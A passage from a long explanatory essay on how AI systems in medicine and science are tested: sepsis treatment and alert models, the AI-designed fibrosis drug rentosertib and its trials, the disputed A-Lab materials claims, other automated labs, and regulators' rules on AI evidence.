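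The researchers calculated that an unrecorded factor could also explain the result if it raised both agreement with the system and the risk of death by about 45%. Such a factor is plausible in intensive care, and the records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors had controlled it. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had found no significant reduction in deaths, although those trials did not test this system's timing. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, told CHEST Physician in *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

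### Tests that do not depend on old outcomes

In their 2019 reply, the AI Clinician's developers called it "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses. Some of them later joined safety engineers to look for dangerous advice. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazards, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Doctors had made such choices at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, and the original system would have done so at 20,079. Retraining the system with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice reduced the number to 18,929.

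For this check, as for the ACAS Xu properties, somebody writes down what the system must not do and counts the violations, without having to guess which patients would have lived. But a penalty discourages hazardous doses and doesn't rule them out, so thousands of such recommendations remained. A run-time guard could block them all, though it would also block some treatments that doctors choose deliberately, such as keeping blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages.

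The same study also estimated each policy's value from past outcomes, and gave the original system 99.5, the safer one 90 and the doctors 0. If the scale was the same as in 2018, these scores would mean that almost every patient would survive under the original system and that half had died under the doctors, but only about a fifth of the Boston patients had died within 90 days. These scores are a good reason to trust the count of hazards more than the estimated values.

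Britain's National Institute for Health Research has funded a project to validate the AI Clinician. The vasopressin researchers plan to use their system in clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. Neither system seems to have results from a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients receive the system's advice.

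Researchers can also test how doctors respond to advice without putting patients at risk. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical-care physicians chose treatments for patient cases from a grid of options, and experts rated the quality of each option. Such an experiment can show whether advice leads doctors to make worse choices, but it cannot show that a system is better than the experts, because the choices are judged by the experts' ratings.

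### Epic's sepsis alert

While researchers argued about a system that no hospital used, hundreds of American hospitals had installed a sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records. Outsiders had hardly tested the model, which calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when it is high, leaving the treatment to them.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. When they compared a patient who developed sepsis with one who didn't, the model had given the first a higher score 63% of the time. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, and guessing would achieve 50%.

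At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Doctors had already given prompt antibiotics to most of the patients it caught, so it identified only 183 whose treatment was late. It raised about 38 alerts for each patient who might have benefited, and staff who receive so many false alarms are likely to start ignoring the alerts.

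Testing an alert's accuracy is much easier than testing a treatment policy, because it only requires comparing the scores with what happened next, not estimating what would have happened under different treatment. Any hospital could have run the model silently for a few months before letting it alert staff. It would also have had to check what data the model had when it produced each score. Epic's model used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input, so it could alert staff after a doctor had already suspected an infection. Similarly, the AI Clinician received some laboratory results in its tests before doctors would have seen them.

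In 2022 Epic made its model less dependent on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. That year the FDA said in guidance that it regards software that predicts sepsis as a medical device, and in 2024 it authorised one such product, Sepsis ImmunoScore.

An accurate alert doesn't necessarily save lives, and studies that test whether it does can again end up comparing unlike patients. A large study linked another alert, TREWS, to fewer deaths. It compared patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts staff didn't confirm in that time. Critics replied that the rest of the two groups' care had probably differed too, and that the study hadn't adjusted for this.

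## Rentosertib: an AI-designed drug and the clinical trials that test it

The AI Clinician's developers could only estimate its effects from old records, but a company with a new drug normally has to test it on patients in randomised trials, often against a placebo. Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of untreated patients within two to three years. Learning systems singled out the protein that rentosertib blocks and proposed chemical structures for the drug. In September 2026, the first patient in a phase 3 trial took the drug. Phase 3 is the large test that usually comes before a company applies for approval.

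### A ranking with filters set by people

Most drugs work by attaching to a particular protein, called the target, and changing what it does. A well-designed drug aimed at the wrong target can still do nothing for patients, and its maker may not find out for years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the drug company Insilico Medicine used its program PandaOmics to search for a target. The program combined several methods of ranking genes. Some used gene activity and other measurements from patients' lung tissue, some used known connections between proteins, and others searched the text of scientific papers, grant applications and trial records.

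Insilico's staff limited the search to kinases (enzymes that switch other proteins on or off) and related receptors. Candidates also had to be fairly new as drug targets and possible to block with a small molecule. A kinase called TNIK ranked first on this restricted list, which doesn't make it the most promising of all human genes. According to Insilico Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Drug Discovery*, the program proposed 20 targets and the company selected TNIK for thorough study.

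PandaOmics's developers tested it by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it predicted the targets that drug companies pursued afterwards. This measures how well it anticipates the industry, which is only a proxy for benefit to patients, because many of the targets companies pursue turn out to be useless.

Ren and his co-authors cite earlier work connecting TNIK to several of the signalling pathways behind scarring, and an older TNIK blocker had already counteracted a scarring-related change in lung cancer cells. Zuojun Xu, who leads the phase 3 trial, therefore went too far in saying that TNIK had never been linked to fibrosis before, but the proposal to treat IPF by blocking it was new.

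### Thirty models and the chemists' choices

A second program, Chemistry42, designed molecules to block TNIK. It ran 30 generative models at once to produce new chemical structures. Software scored the structures, and the models used the shared scores to improve later proposals.

The scientists directed the program to the pocket where TNIK holds ATP, the molecule that fuels it, because many kinase drugs work there. They required a hydrogen bond at one spot and favoured structures with an oily part that would fill a cavity behind the pocket. Filling that cavity helps a drug block one kinase and spare others. The program returned many candidates. Wang (2025), Insilico's general counsel, explains in *Navigating the USPTO's AI inventorship guidance in AI-driven drug discovery* that there can be hundreds, that scientists may adjust the settings and rerun the models several times, and that they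 don't simply take the structure with the highest score.

The first compounds chemists made blocked TNIK at very low concentrations, but they were poor drugs. Liver enzymes broke them down quickly, they interfered with enzymes that clear other medicines, and they barely dissolved. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, notes that finding a molecule that binds to a protein addresses only some of the properties a drug needs. Strong binding is a proxy goal, and Insilico needed another round of design and testing to arrive at rentosertib.

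The perspective also warns that a program can learn the wrong cue. In one dataset of bitter and non-bitter compounds, a selection program picked out fragments of sugar rings as signs of bitterness. Many natural products are bitter and also contain sugars, so the rings were correlated with the taste without properly explaining it, much as grass was correlated with the road for ALVINN. A chemist can spot the sugar rings, but most biases in chemical data are harder to see. Laboratory tests give some protection, because a molecule that scored well for a bad reason will probably perform poorly in them.

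Of the 430 kinases tested, rentosertib acted most strongly on TNIK. In mice with lungs scarred by a chemical, the lowest dose reduced the scarred area by more than half, and the animals' breathing improved about as much as it did with nintedanib, an approved IPF drug.

| Step | Done by machine | Done by people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Scored and ranked genes | Chose the disease, the data and the filters; selected TNIK |
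| Designing molecules | Generated and scored structures | Chose the pocket and the required contacts; adjusted the settings |
| Choosing what to make | Ranked the candidates | Selected compounds for synthesis |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Analysed some of the data | Designed the tests and judged the results |
| Clinical trials | No reported decisions | Set the doses, patients and endpoints |

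The chemical database ChEBI defines rentosertib as a drug "generated entirely by generative artificial intelligence", but the law firm Steptoe points out that Insilico's two American patents on it name only human inventors, as the law requires. Insilico has a commercial reason to emphasise the software's contribution, while patent law gives it a reason to emphasise the work of its scientists. The software did much of the searching and had a large influence on the result. Its autonomy was still low, because people could reject its proposals at every step and no proposal reached a patient without their approval.

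### Eighteen months out of ten years

PandaOmics proposed TNIK in 2019, and Insilico nominated rentosertib for development about 18 months later, in early 2021. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives the industry average for reaching this stage as 2.5 to 4 years, so the company saved 1 to 2.5 years. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* repeats an estimated cost of about $150,000 for this stage but advises caution because the figures come from the industry.

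Testing in people has taken much longer, and faster design cannot shorten a trial that has to follow each patient for a year. Eight volunteers in Australia received a tiny dose in November 2021. A phase 1 trial of 78 healthy people in New Zealand ran from February to November 2022, and the phase 2a trial in China ran from June 2023 to August 2024. Xu expects approval three to four years after phase 3 starts if things go well, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). That would be 2029 or 2030, at least ten years after the ranking.

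### Twelve weeks with 71 patients

The phase 2a trial compared three dosing schedules with a placebo at 22 sites. Its main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which falls as the lungs scar. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL (95% interval +10.9 to +185.9) among patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL (−116.1 to +75.6) among those on placebo.

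| Arm | Patients | With any adverse event | With a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

Abnormal liver function and diarrhoea were among the most common adverse events. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were also the most common reasons for stopping treatment. There was little sign of this in phase 1, because healthy volunteers took daily doses for only a week and had mostly mild symptoms.

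Insilico describes serious events as infrequent in every arm, but seven of the 18 patients on 60 mg, the most promising dose, had one, compared with three patients on placebo. These counts include events that the drug may not have caused. Even if it caused none of them, chance would put at least seven of these ten patients in the 60 mg arm about 16% of the time. The trial therefore doesn't prove that this dose is dangerous, but it is far too small to show that it is safe.

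About half of the patients were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, both approved drugs. Saintsing reported in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* that side effects were most common in those who took nintedanib, which can cause diarrhoea by itself.

### What arms of 18 can detect

The interval for the 60 mg arm lies entirely above zero, but it describes the change within that arm. To judge the drug, we need the difference from placebo, which is 98.4 + 20.3 = 118.7 mL. Its margin of error combines the margins of both arms:

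√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 mL.

By this rough calculation, the interval for the difference runs from −11 to +249 mL, which is consistent with a very large benefit or none. The review that repeated the cost estimate also wrongly described the 98.4 mL as a statistically significant improvement over placebo.

The published intervals imply that individual changes had a standard deviation (σ) of about 180 mL. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% threshold, each arm needs about

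n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

patients.

| True difference from placebo after 12 weeks | Patients needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 168 mL | 18 |
| 119 mL | 36 |
| 60 mL | 141 |
| 25 mL | about 810 |

The last row is roughly the effect nintedanib would have. *Disease Mechanisms and Therapeutic Advances in Idiopathic and Progressive Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that nintedanib reduced the yearly loss of lung capacity by 94 mL in one of its two main trials and 125 mL in the other, with 1,066 patients in total. If the benefit accrues evenly over the year, that is about 25 mL in 12 weeks. Rentosertib's apparent effect is nearly five times as large, but small trials often exaggerate effects, particularly when readers focus on the best of several arms. Even if none of the three dosing schedules worked, the best-performing arm would on average come out about 36 mL above the true value.

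A single bad measurement can also substantially affect the results, since an error of 600 mL in one patient moves the average of a 17-person arm by about 35 mL. In two patients, one of them on placebo, lung capacity differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment. Insilico published an extra analysis that excluded them.

Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who was not involved in the trial, raised a different worry in Saintsing's article. Rentosertib seemed to add nothing for patients already taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, and he would want to know why before starting a larger trial. Insilico reports a similar trend with and without those drugs. With about nine patients in each subgroup of each arm, the data can't show who is right. Cruwys also noted that Insilico had used the industry's standard datasets and animal models, which had produced no new IPF treatment in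 14 years. (The FDA did approve one, nerandomilast, in October 2025.)

Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. In *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype*, another drug slowed the loss of lung capacity until week 10, as it had in its phase 2a trial, so a 12-week trial would have ended with a promising result. After week 16 the effect reversed, and patients on the higher dose ended up worse than the control group and had sudden deteriorations more often. This may have happened partly because patients stopped their existing treatment to take pamufetinib.

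### The phase 3 trial

GENESIS-IPF-3, which began on 9 September 2026, is much better suited to the question. Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and give them a daily dose of rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors will know who is getting the drug. The main endpoint is the annual rate of decline in forced vital capacity, and the most important secondary endpoint is the time until the disease first progresses.

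If half of the patients receive the drug and yearly changes have an assumed standard deviation of about 270 mL, the trial will have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 85 mL. Nintedanib achieved slightly more than that, so a drug as good as nintedanib should probably pass. A benefit may be harder to show in patients who also take nintedanib.

The trial will be less able to detect rare harms. If none of 160 treated patients developed liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.9%, by the rule of three. The company will also have to show that the results apply outside China. It believes its Chinese patients resemble patients elsewhere, and a separate phase 2a trial in the United States was still enrolling when the Chinese results appeared.

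### How AI-discovered drugs have done so far

In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues published a first count in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* Of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1, 21 (88%) had succeeded, well above the historical average. In phase 2, 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence interval for the phase 2 rate runs from 12% to 74%, so AI could have halved the usual success rate or nearly doubled it.

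The pattern makes sense, though. Phase 1 mostly tests whether people can tolerate and absorb a molecule, and design software can optimise for related properties. Phase 2 tests whether blocking the target helps patients. Researchers have far less data for training a program to predict that, and much of it comes from mice.

Later results are mixed. *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI*, a newsletter article, lists drugs from BenevolentAI and Recursion among the phase 2 failures and notes that regulators have approved no AI-discovered drug. BenevolentAI's eczema cream did no better than placebo in 2023. Recursion stopped work on a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain in 2025, after longer follow-up failed to confirm an encouraging early result. In December 2025, however, Takeda reported that its psoriasis pill zasocitinib had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. The pill's designers relied heavily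 on simulations of molecular physics as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition.

IPF is a difficult disease in which to seek a first success for AI-designed drugs. Novara, Chirulli and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, examined 19 registered studies of new IPF treatments and concluded that few laboratory ideas had so far become useful drugs.

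### Why a machine can design the drug

A randomised trial can show whether rentosertib works without anyone understanding PandaOmics or Chemistry42, because it measures the effect of the pill itself. The result would be equally valid if a chemist had designed the molecule or drawn its structure at random. Even if the software ranked TNIK first for a bad reason, the trial would still show whether blocking TNIK helps.

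The pill also stays the same, whereas Waymo's crash record combines many versions of its software. Every patient in the phase 3 trial should receive the same molecule, and patients will still receive it after approval. The learning systems finished their work before the first volunteer took a dose, so regulators don't need to predict what those systems will do next. This is a good reason to let companies design drugs by almost any method, including ones nobody can explain.

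Trials provide this protection by exposing volunteers to the risk of bad candidates. They can also pass useless drugs if enough are tested. Suppose that companies bring 100 drugs to phase 3, that 10 of them work, and that a trial passes 90% of working drugs and 2.5% of useless ones. About 9 working drugs and 2 useless ones pass. If cheaper design raises the number of drugs to 1,000 but still only 10 work, about 25 useless ones pass alongside the 9. Requiring each drug to succeed in two separate trials, as nintedanib did, would cut the 25 to fewer than one. Phase 2 trials are supposed to remove most of the failures before phase 3, so companies that use AI to produce more candidates need to test them just as strictly.

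### Where a trial protects less

The argument weakens when a model does more than propose the drug. If it replaces animal tests, its mistakes can harm the first volunteers. Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests in 2022, and in April 2025 the FDA published a plan to phase out many of them, starting with antibody drugs and relying partly on computer models of toxicity. Animal tests are often poor guides to human safety, so a model doesn't have to be perfect to improve on them. But someone should compare its predictions with what happened to people who took earlier drugs, including drugs unlike those it learned from. Starting with tiny doses also helps, and Rentosertib's first volunteers received 100 micrograms, a six-hundredth of the later 60 mg dose.

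Models can also select the patients. Insilico suggests that COL1A1, a protein in the blood, might predict who will respond best to rentosertib. The company found that, over the 12 weeks, patients whose COL1A1 fell tended to gain lung capacity. Doctors can't know that change before treatment starts, so it can't yet help them decide whom to treat. Even with a better predictor, a trial restricted to the patients a model picks is evidence only about such patients. If doctors then need the model to choose who gets the drug, a learning system is again making decisions in the clinic and needs its own evidence, as IDx-DR did.

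The protection is weakest when a model supplies part of the result. Suppose a company replaces the placebo group with a model that predicts untreated patients will lose 200 mL of lung capacity a year, when they would actually lose 150 mL. A drug with no effect will then seem to save 50 mL a year, and enrolling more patients will make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

The same model is much safer if the trial keeps its placebo group. Statisticians can use the predictions to adjust for differences between patients, and because patients are assigned to the drug or placebo at random, errors in the predictions don't favour either group on average. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the real outcomes, the trial needs only 1 − r² times as many patients, or a quarter fewer when r is 0.5. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a favourable opinion on one such method,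 PROCOVA, in 2022.

Insilico's work on ageing raises a similar problem. The company reports that six ageing clocks, models that estimate biological age from a biological sample, gave lower readings after patients took rentosertib. Insilico had favoured TNIK partly because the gene features prominently in such clocks. A drug that blocks TNIK might lower the readings without making anyone live longer or stay healthier, and researchers could find out only by running a trial that measures health or survival.

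### The regulators' rules on AI evidence

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, reflects this difference. It leaves drug discovery out entirely, so it wouldn't cover PandaOmics' ranking or Chemistry42's designs. It applies when a model produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and sets out seven steps for the company:

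1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's exact role and the other evidence available.
3. Assess the risk of relying on it.
4. Plan how to test whether it is credible in that role.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for the role.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model decides which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay under observation. Both factors are high, so the model needs strong evidence. In another, a model checks how full the vials are in a factory. A mistake could still matter, but staff also measure a sample of vials before release, so the decision doesn't rest on the model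 alone.

If a model fails at step 7, the company can reduce its reliance on the model by adding other evidence, test the model further, improve it, or drop that use. The framework sensibly requires more where an error would do more harm. But it sets no pass marks, and the company is the first to assess its own model's risk. The FDA therefore encourages companies to discuss the assessment and the plan with it early, before they have results.

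In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA jointly published ten principles for good AI practice in drug development. They ask companies to define what a model is for, match the testing to the risk, document where the data came from, and keep monitoring the model while it is in use. Neither the principles nor FDA guidance is legally binding, but the regulators may reject evidence from a company that ignores them.

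The EMA is more specific about trials in its 2024 paper on AI. It asks companies to lock every model before anyone opens the data that will test the drug. Otherwise, a company could keep adjusting a model until the drug appeared to work. A draft European annex on medicine factories, published in July 2025, would similarly keep models that continue to learn during use out of critical manufacturing decisions.

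## The A-Lab: a laboratory that chose and judged its own experiments

At the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, software chose the experiments and decided whether they had worked. The programs that designed rentosertib, by contrast, played no part in measuring whether it helped patients. In November 2023 the A-Lab's developers reported that the lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists then examined the same measurements and concluded that none of the materials was new.

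### How a closed loop chooses its next experiment

In an automated laboratory of this kind, a model proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, software interprets the measurements, and the model uses the result to choose the next experiment. Engineers call this a closed loop because it can run without a person approving each step. Such a laboratory is a continuing learner, since every result can change what it does next.

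The model has to choose between experiments that will probably go well and experiments that would teach it more. Many laboratories handle this with Bayesian optimisation, in which the model gives every candidate a predicted result μ and an uncertainty σ. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes one laboratory that made nanocrystals this way. A common rule is to run the candidate with the highest value of

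score = μ + kσ,

where a larger k favours candidates about which the model knows little. Here are three invented recipes, with yields in per cent:

| Recipe | Predicted yield (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | **60** | 65 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 50 | **70** | 90 |
| C | 25 | 35 | 25 | 60 | **95** |

The laboratory runs A if k is below about 0.67, B if k is between 0.67 and 1.67, and C if it is higher. Suppose that k is 1, so the robots make B, and the instrument reads a yield of 40% with an error of about 10 points. The model weights its old prediction and the new reading by the inverse squares of their uncertainties:

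new μ = (50/20² + 40/10²) / (1/20² + 1/10²) = 42.

After one disappointing result, the uncertainty falls from 20 to 9 and B's score drops to 51, so the laboratory next tries A, a better recipe.

### Seventeen days of baking powders

The A-Lab makes inorganic powders by mixing ingredients and heating them. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) explain that people chose the targets. They searched the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures, for compounds that were missing from a standard catalogue of known crystals and should be stable in air. From the 146 that qualified, they picked 58 whose ingredients were easy to get.

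For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of ingredients by analogy with similar compounds, and another model suggested a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. Software then estimated how much of the product was the target. If the estimate was more than half, the A-Lab counted the target as made, and otherwise it proposed new recipes.

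The A-Lab chose new recipes using chemistry, not the score above. It recorded which pairs of substances had reacted in earlier attempts and avoided routes that stalled at a stable intermediate. One calcium iron phosphate had formed poorly because the last reaction released only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The software found a route where the last reaction released 77 thousandths, and the yield rose by about 70%.

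The A-Lab tested 353 recipes. By the developers' current count, it made 36 targets, 30 of them from recipes based on published ones, so only six depended on learning from failure. Staff loaded the powders, and they analysed the X-ray data by hand when the software's result fitted badly.

### Reading the X-ray patterns

A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms. For layers a distance d apart and X-rays of wavelength λ, a peak can appear at the angle θ where

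λ = 2d sin θ.

A powder therefore produces a pattern of peaks that helps identify the compounds in it. In the A-Lab, a neural network predicted which compounds were present. A program trained by reinforcement learning then performed Rietveld refinement, adjusting a model of the mixture until its calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. The program's reward was closeness of fit, a proxy goal because different structures can produce nearly the same pattern.

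Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through all 43 materials that the developers had claimed, namely the 41 from the A-Lab and two that people had finished by hand. In seven of them, by the A-Lab's own figures, the target made up less than half of the product. Among the other 36, the critics found at least one of these faults in 35:

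| Fault alleged | Materials affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern very badly | 18 |
| The refinement used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted ordering of atoms, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

A bad fit matters because a strong peak that the model doesn't account for may come from another substance. If the software hasn't identified what else is in the powder, it can't establish that the target makes up more than half. Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, told Chemistry World (2024) that the refinement was at a "completely novice human level".

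### When a known compound looks new

The most common fault came from the way databases describe crystals. In an ordered crystal, each kind of atom has its own fixed places, while in a disordered one, two or more kinds share the same places at random. Calculations can't easily put three-quarters of a magnesium atom and a quarter of a nickel atom in one place, so the Materials Project lists only ordered structures. A search for unknown compounds will therefore find ordered versions of materials that chemists have long known in disordered form.

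For example, an X-ray pattern can distinguish ordered from disordered Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two materials finished by hand. In the ordered crystal, the pattern of atoms repeats every 4.203 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). For X-rays of wavelength 1.54 ångströms, sin θ is 1.54 / (2 × 4.203) = 0.183, so θ is 10.6° and a peak should appear at 21.1° on the 2θ scale chemists use. In the disordered crystal, reflections from the layers in between cancel this peak. Leeman and colleagues found no peak there.

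They also compared the spacing with those of magnesium oxide (4.2140 ångströms) and nickel oxide (4.1718). In a simple blend, the spacing shifts in proportion to the nickel content, so the share of nickel should be

(4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) = 26%,

or about one metal atom in four, as in the recipe. The powder was almost certainly an ordinary blend of the two oxides, which chemists have studied for years as a catalyst.

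X-rays can't always distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one. Tin and antimony have 50 and 51 electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions of a lead-tin-antimony oxide give nearly identical patterns. Five of the A-Lab's claimed compounds were lead-antimony oxides of this family, and chemists had reported disordered versions of them in the 1980s. The ordered versions may be possible, but anyone who claims to have made one has to provide evidence of the order.

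The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they acknowledge that their own fits could be improved. Their analysis is therefore less reliable on exactly what a powder contained than on whether the developers had ruled out known compounds.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, answered Palgrave's first criticisms with additional data in December 2023. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't support the claim to have discovered new materials, which depends on the refinement being good enough.

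The developers formally corrected the article about two years after publication. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". Readers could easily have missed this, since the original title was *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The correction also removed one compound mistakenly included in the training data. The developers refitted the patterns for the remaining 40 successes by hand, confirming 36 and calling four inconclusive, and outside reviewers assessed this work. The success rate fell from 41 of 58 (71%) to 36 of 57 (63%).

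The two sides now disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The developers count a target as made if the powder has the right composition and basic crystal structure, even when its atoms are disordered. The critics would call many of the same powders known compounds, and both descriptions can be true. They still disagree about some identifications, because the developers say that in all 36 cases the diffraction pattern can't be fitted satisfactorily without the target, whereas Leeman and colleagues fitted several patterns with known compounds alone. The A-Lab can turn a list of formulas into powders quickly, but nobody has shown that it discovered a new material.

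### What a wrong judge does to the loop

Suppose the software in the earlier example counts an impurity as product and reports B's yield as 80% when it is 40%. The model raises its prediction for B to 74%, with an uncertainty of 9, and B's score rises to 83. The laboratory makes B again and gets the same wrong reading. After four readings, the model predicts 78%, with an uncertainty of 5, and the laboratory has still not tried A, which may be the better recipe. As with the sepsis records, more data reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting its error.

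The A-Lab's stopping rule adds another bias, because the laboratory tries again after a wrongly reported failure but stops after a wrongly reported success. The A-Lab ran about six recipes per target. If its software wrongly accepted 5% of failed products, and these errors were independent, it would report making an impossible target 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). If the software mistook a known compound that forms every time for the target, the figure could be close to 100%.

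Physical measurement alone doesn't prevent this. As the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a loop can't detect failures that none of its instruments measure. The A-Lab's developers suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry, which could expose errors that X-rays miss. Staff could also slip in powders known not to contain the target. If the software rejected 60 of these without a mistake, the rule of three would put its rate of false successes below 5%, at least for powders like those. Before the software reports a new compound, it should have to try to explain the pattern with known compounds, as a chemist would.

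### Catalysts, enzymes and drugs in 2026

Judging results is easier in some newer laboratories because they measure what they are trying to improve. Flex-Cat, described in Technology Networks' *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand*, ran 680 experiments on catalysts for making aldehydes, which are used in plastics and other goods. It analysed the products of each reaction and found combinations of catalyst and conditions that were more than 2.5 times as active. People chose the reaction, the 16 chemicals used to tune the catalyst and the target products.

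At an American bioenergy centre called CABBI, a program suggested changes to two industrial enzymes, and robots built and tested the altered enzymes. The scientists chose the enzymes and fed the results into another model, which improved the next round of designs. Activity rose 16-fold in one enzyme and 26-fold in the other, according to AZoM's *Automated Biofoundry Robotics Overcome Low Efficiency Bottlenecks in Protein Design* (2026). The figures for both laboratories come from their own teams, but another laboratory could check them by repeating a few of the best results.

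Language models have also begun to direct experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 worked with Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry system, on a reaction used to make drug-like molecules. GPT-5.4 proposed the topic and suggested that a mild oxidant would help. Maria ran 10,080 tiny reactions, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand at a larger scale for 14 pairs of ingredients and got higher yields for 11, according to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. With so few pairs, the true share that would improve could be anywhere from about half to 95%, but this check didn't depend on Maria's analysis of its own results. Four outside chemists reviewed whether the finding was new. People wrote the prompts, corrected some procedures, approved the experiments and wrote the paper.

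Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Maria had a worse start on another reaction. Chemists adjusted the plan for 384 experiments, but neither they nor the software noticed that almost all of the experiments contained two ingredients that didn't work together. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that chemists found the cause after the reactions had failed. A revised series succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts, and six of the last seven reactions worked. Because the measurements were sound, the bad plan wasted a batch of experiments but didn't lead to a false discovery.

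In biology, a sound measurement may answer only part of the question. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) describes GALILEO, a system that designs possible drugs and has robots make them. Its developers measured electric currents through cells and found that one compound blocked particular channels in the cell membrane more than related ones. This is good evidence of the compound's effect on those channels, but it doesn't show that the compound would help a patient. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts biology with mathematics, where a program can often check an answer immediately at almost no cost. She proposes that scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

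At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a language model helped design tests of how yeast copes with chemical stress. A separate program had searched about 60,000 recorded facts for patterns, which led to 1,933 hypotheses. Researchers chose five amino acids to study, and the laboratory measured the yeast's growth and chemistry. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that a related compound, aminoadipate, partly protected the yeast from formic acid. People set the limits of the research and still did some of the handling.

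Some systems check a plan before any robot moves. AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, has a language model review its own instructions against a checklist. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that reviews without the checklist caught wrong amounts of chemicals better but sometimes added unnecessary water. A model that reviews its own work may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake, so a person still reviews the plan before the robot runs it.

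The A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). People set its direction and refine its machines. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who can look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. A misread X-ray pattern doesn't stop the robots, so people will find one only if they check results that look like successes.

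## The arguments and laws on how much autonomy to grant

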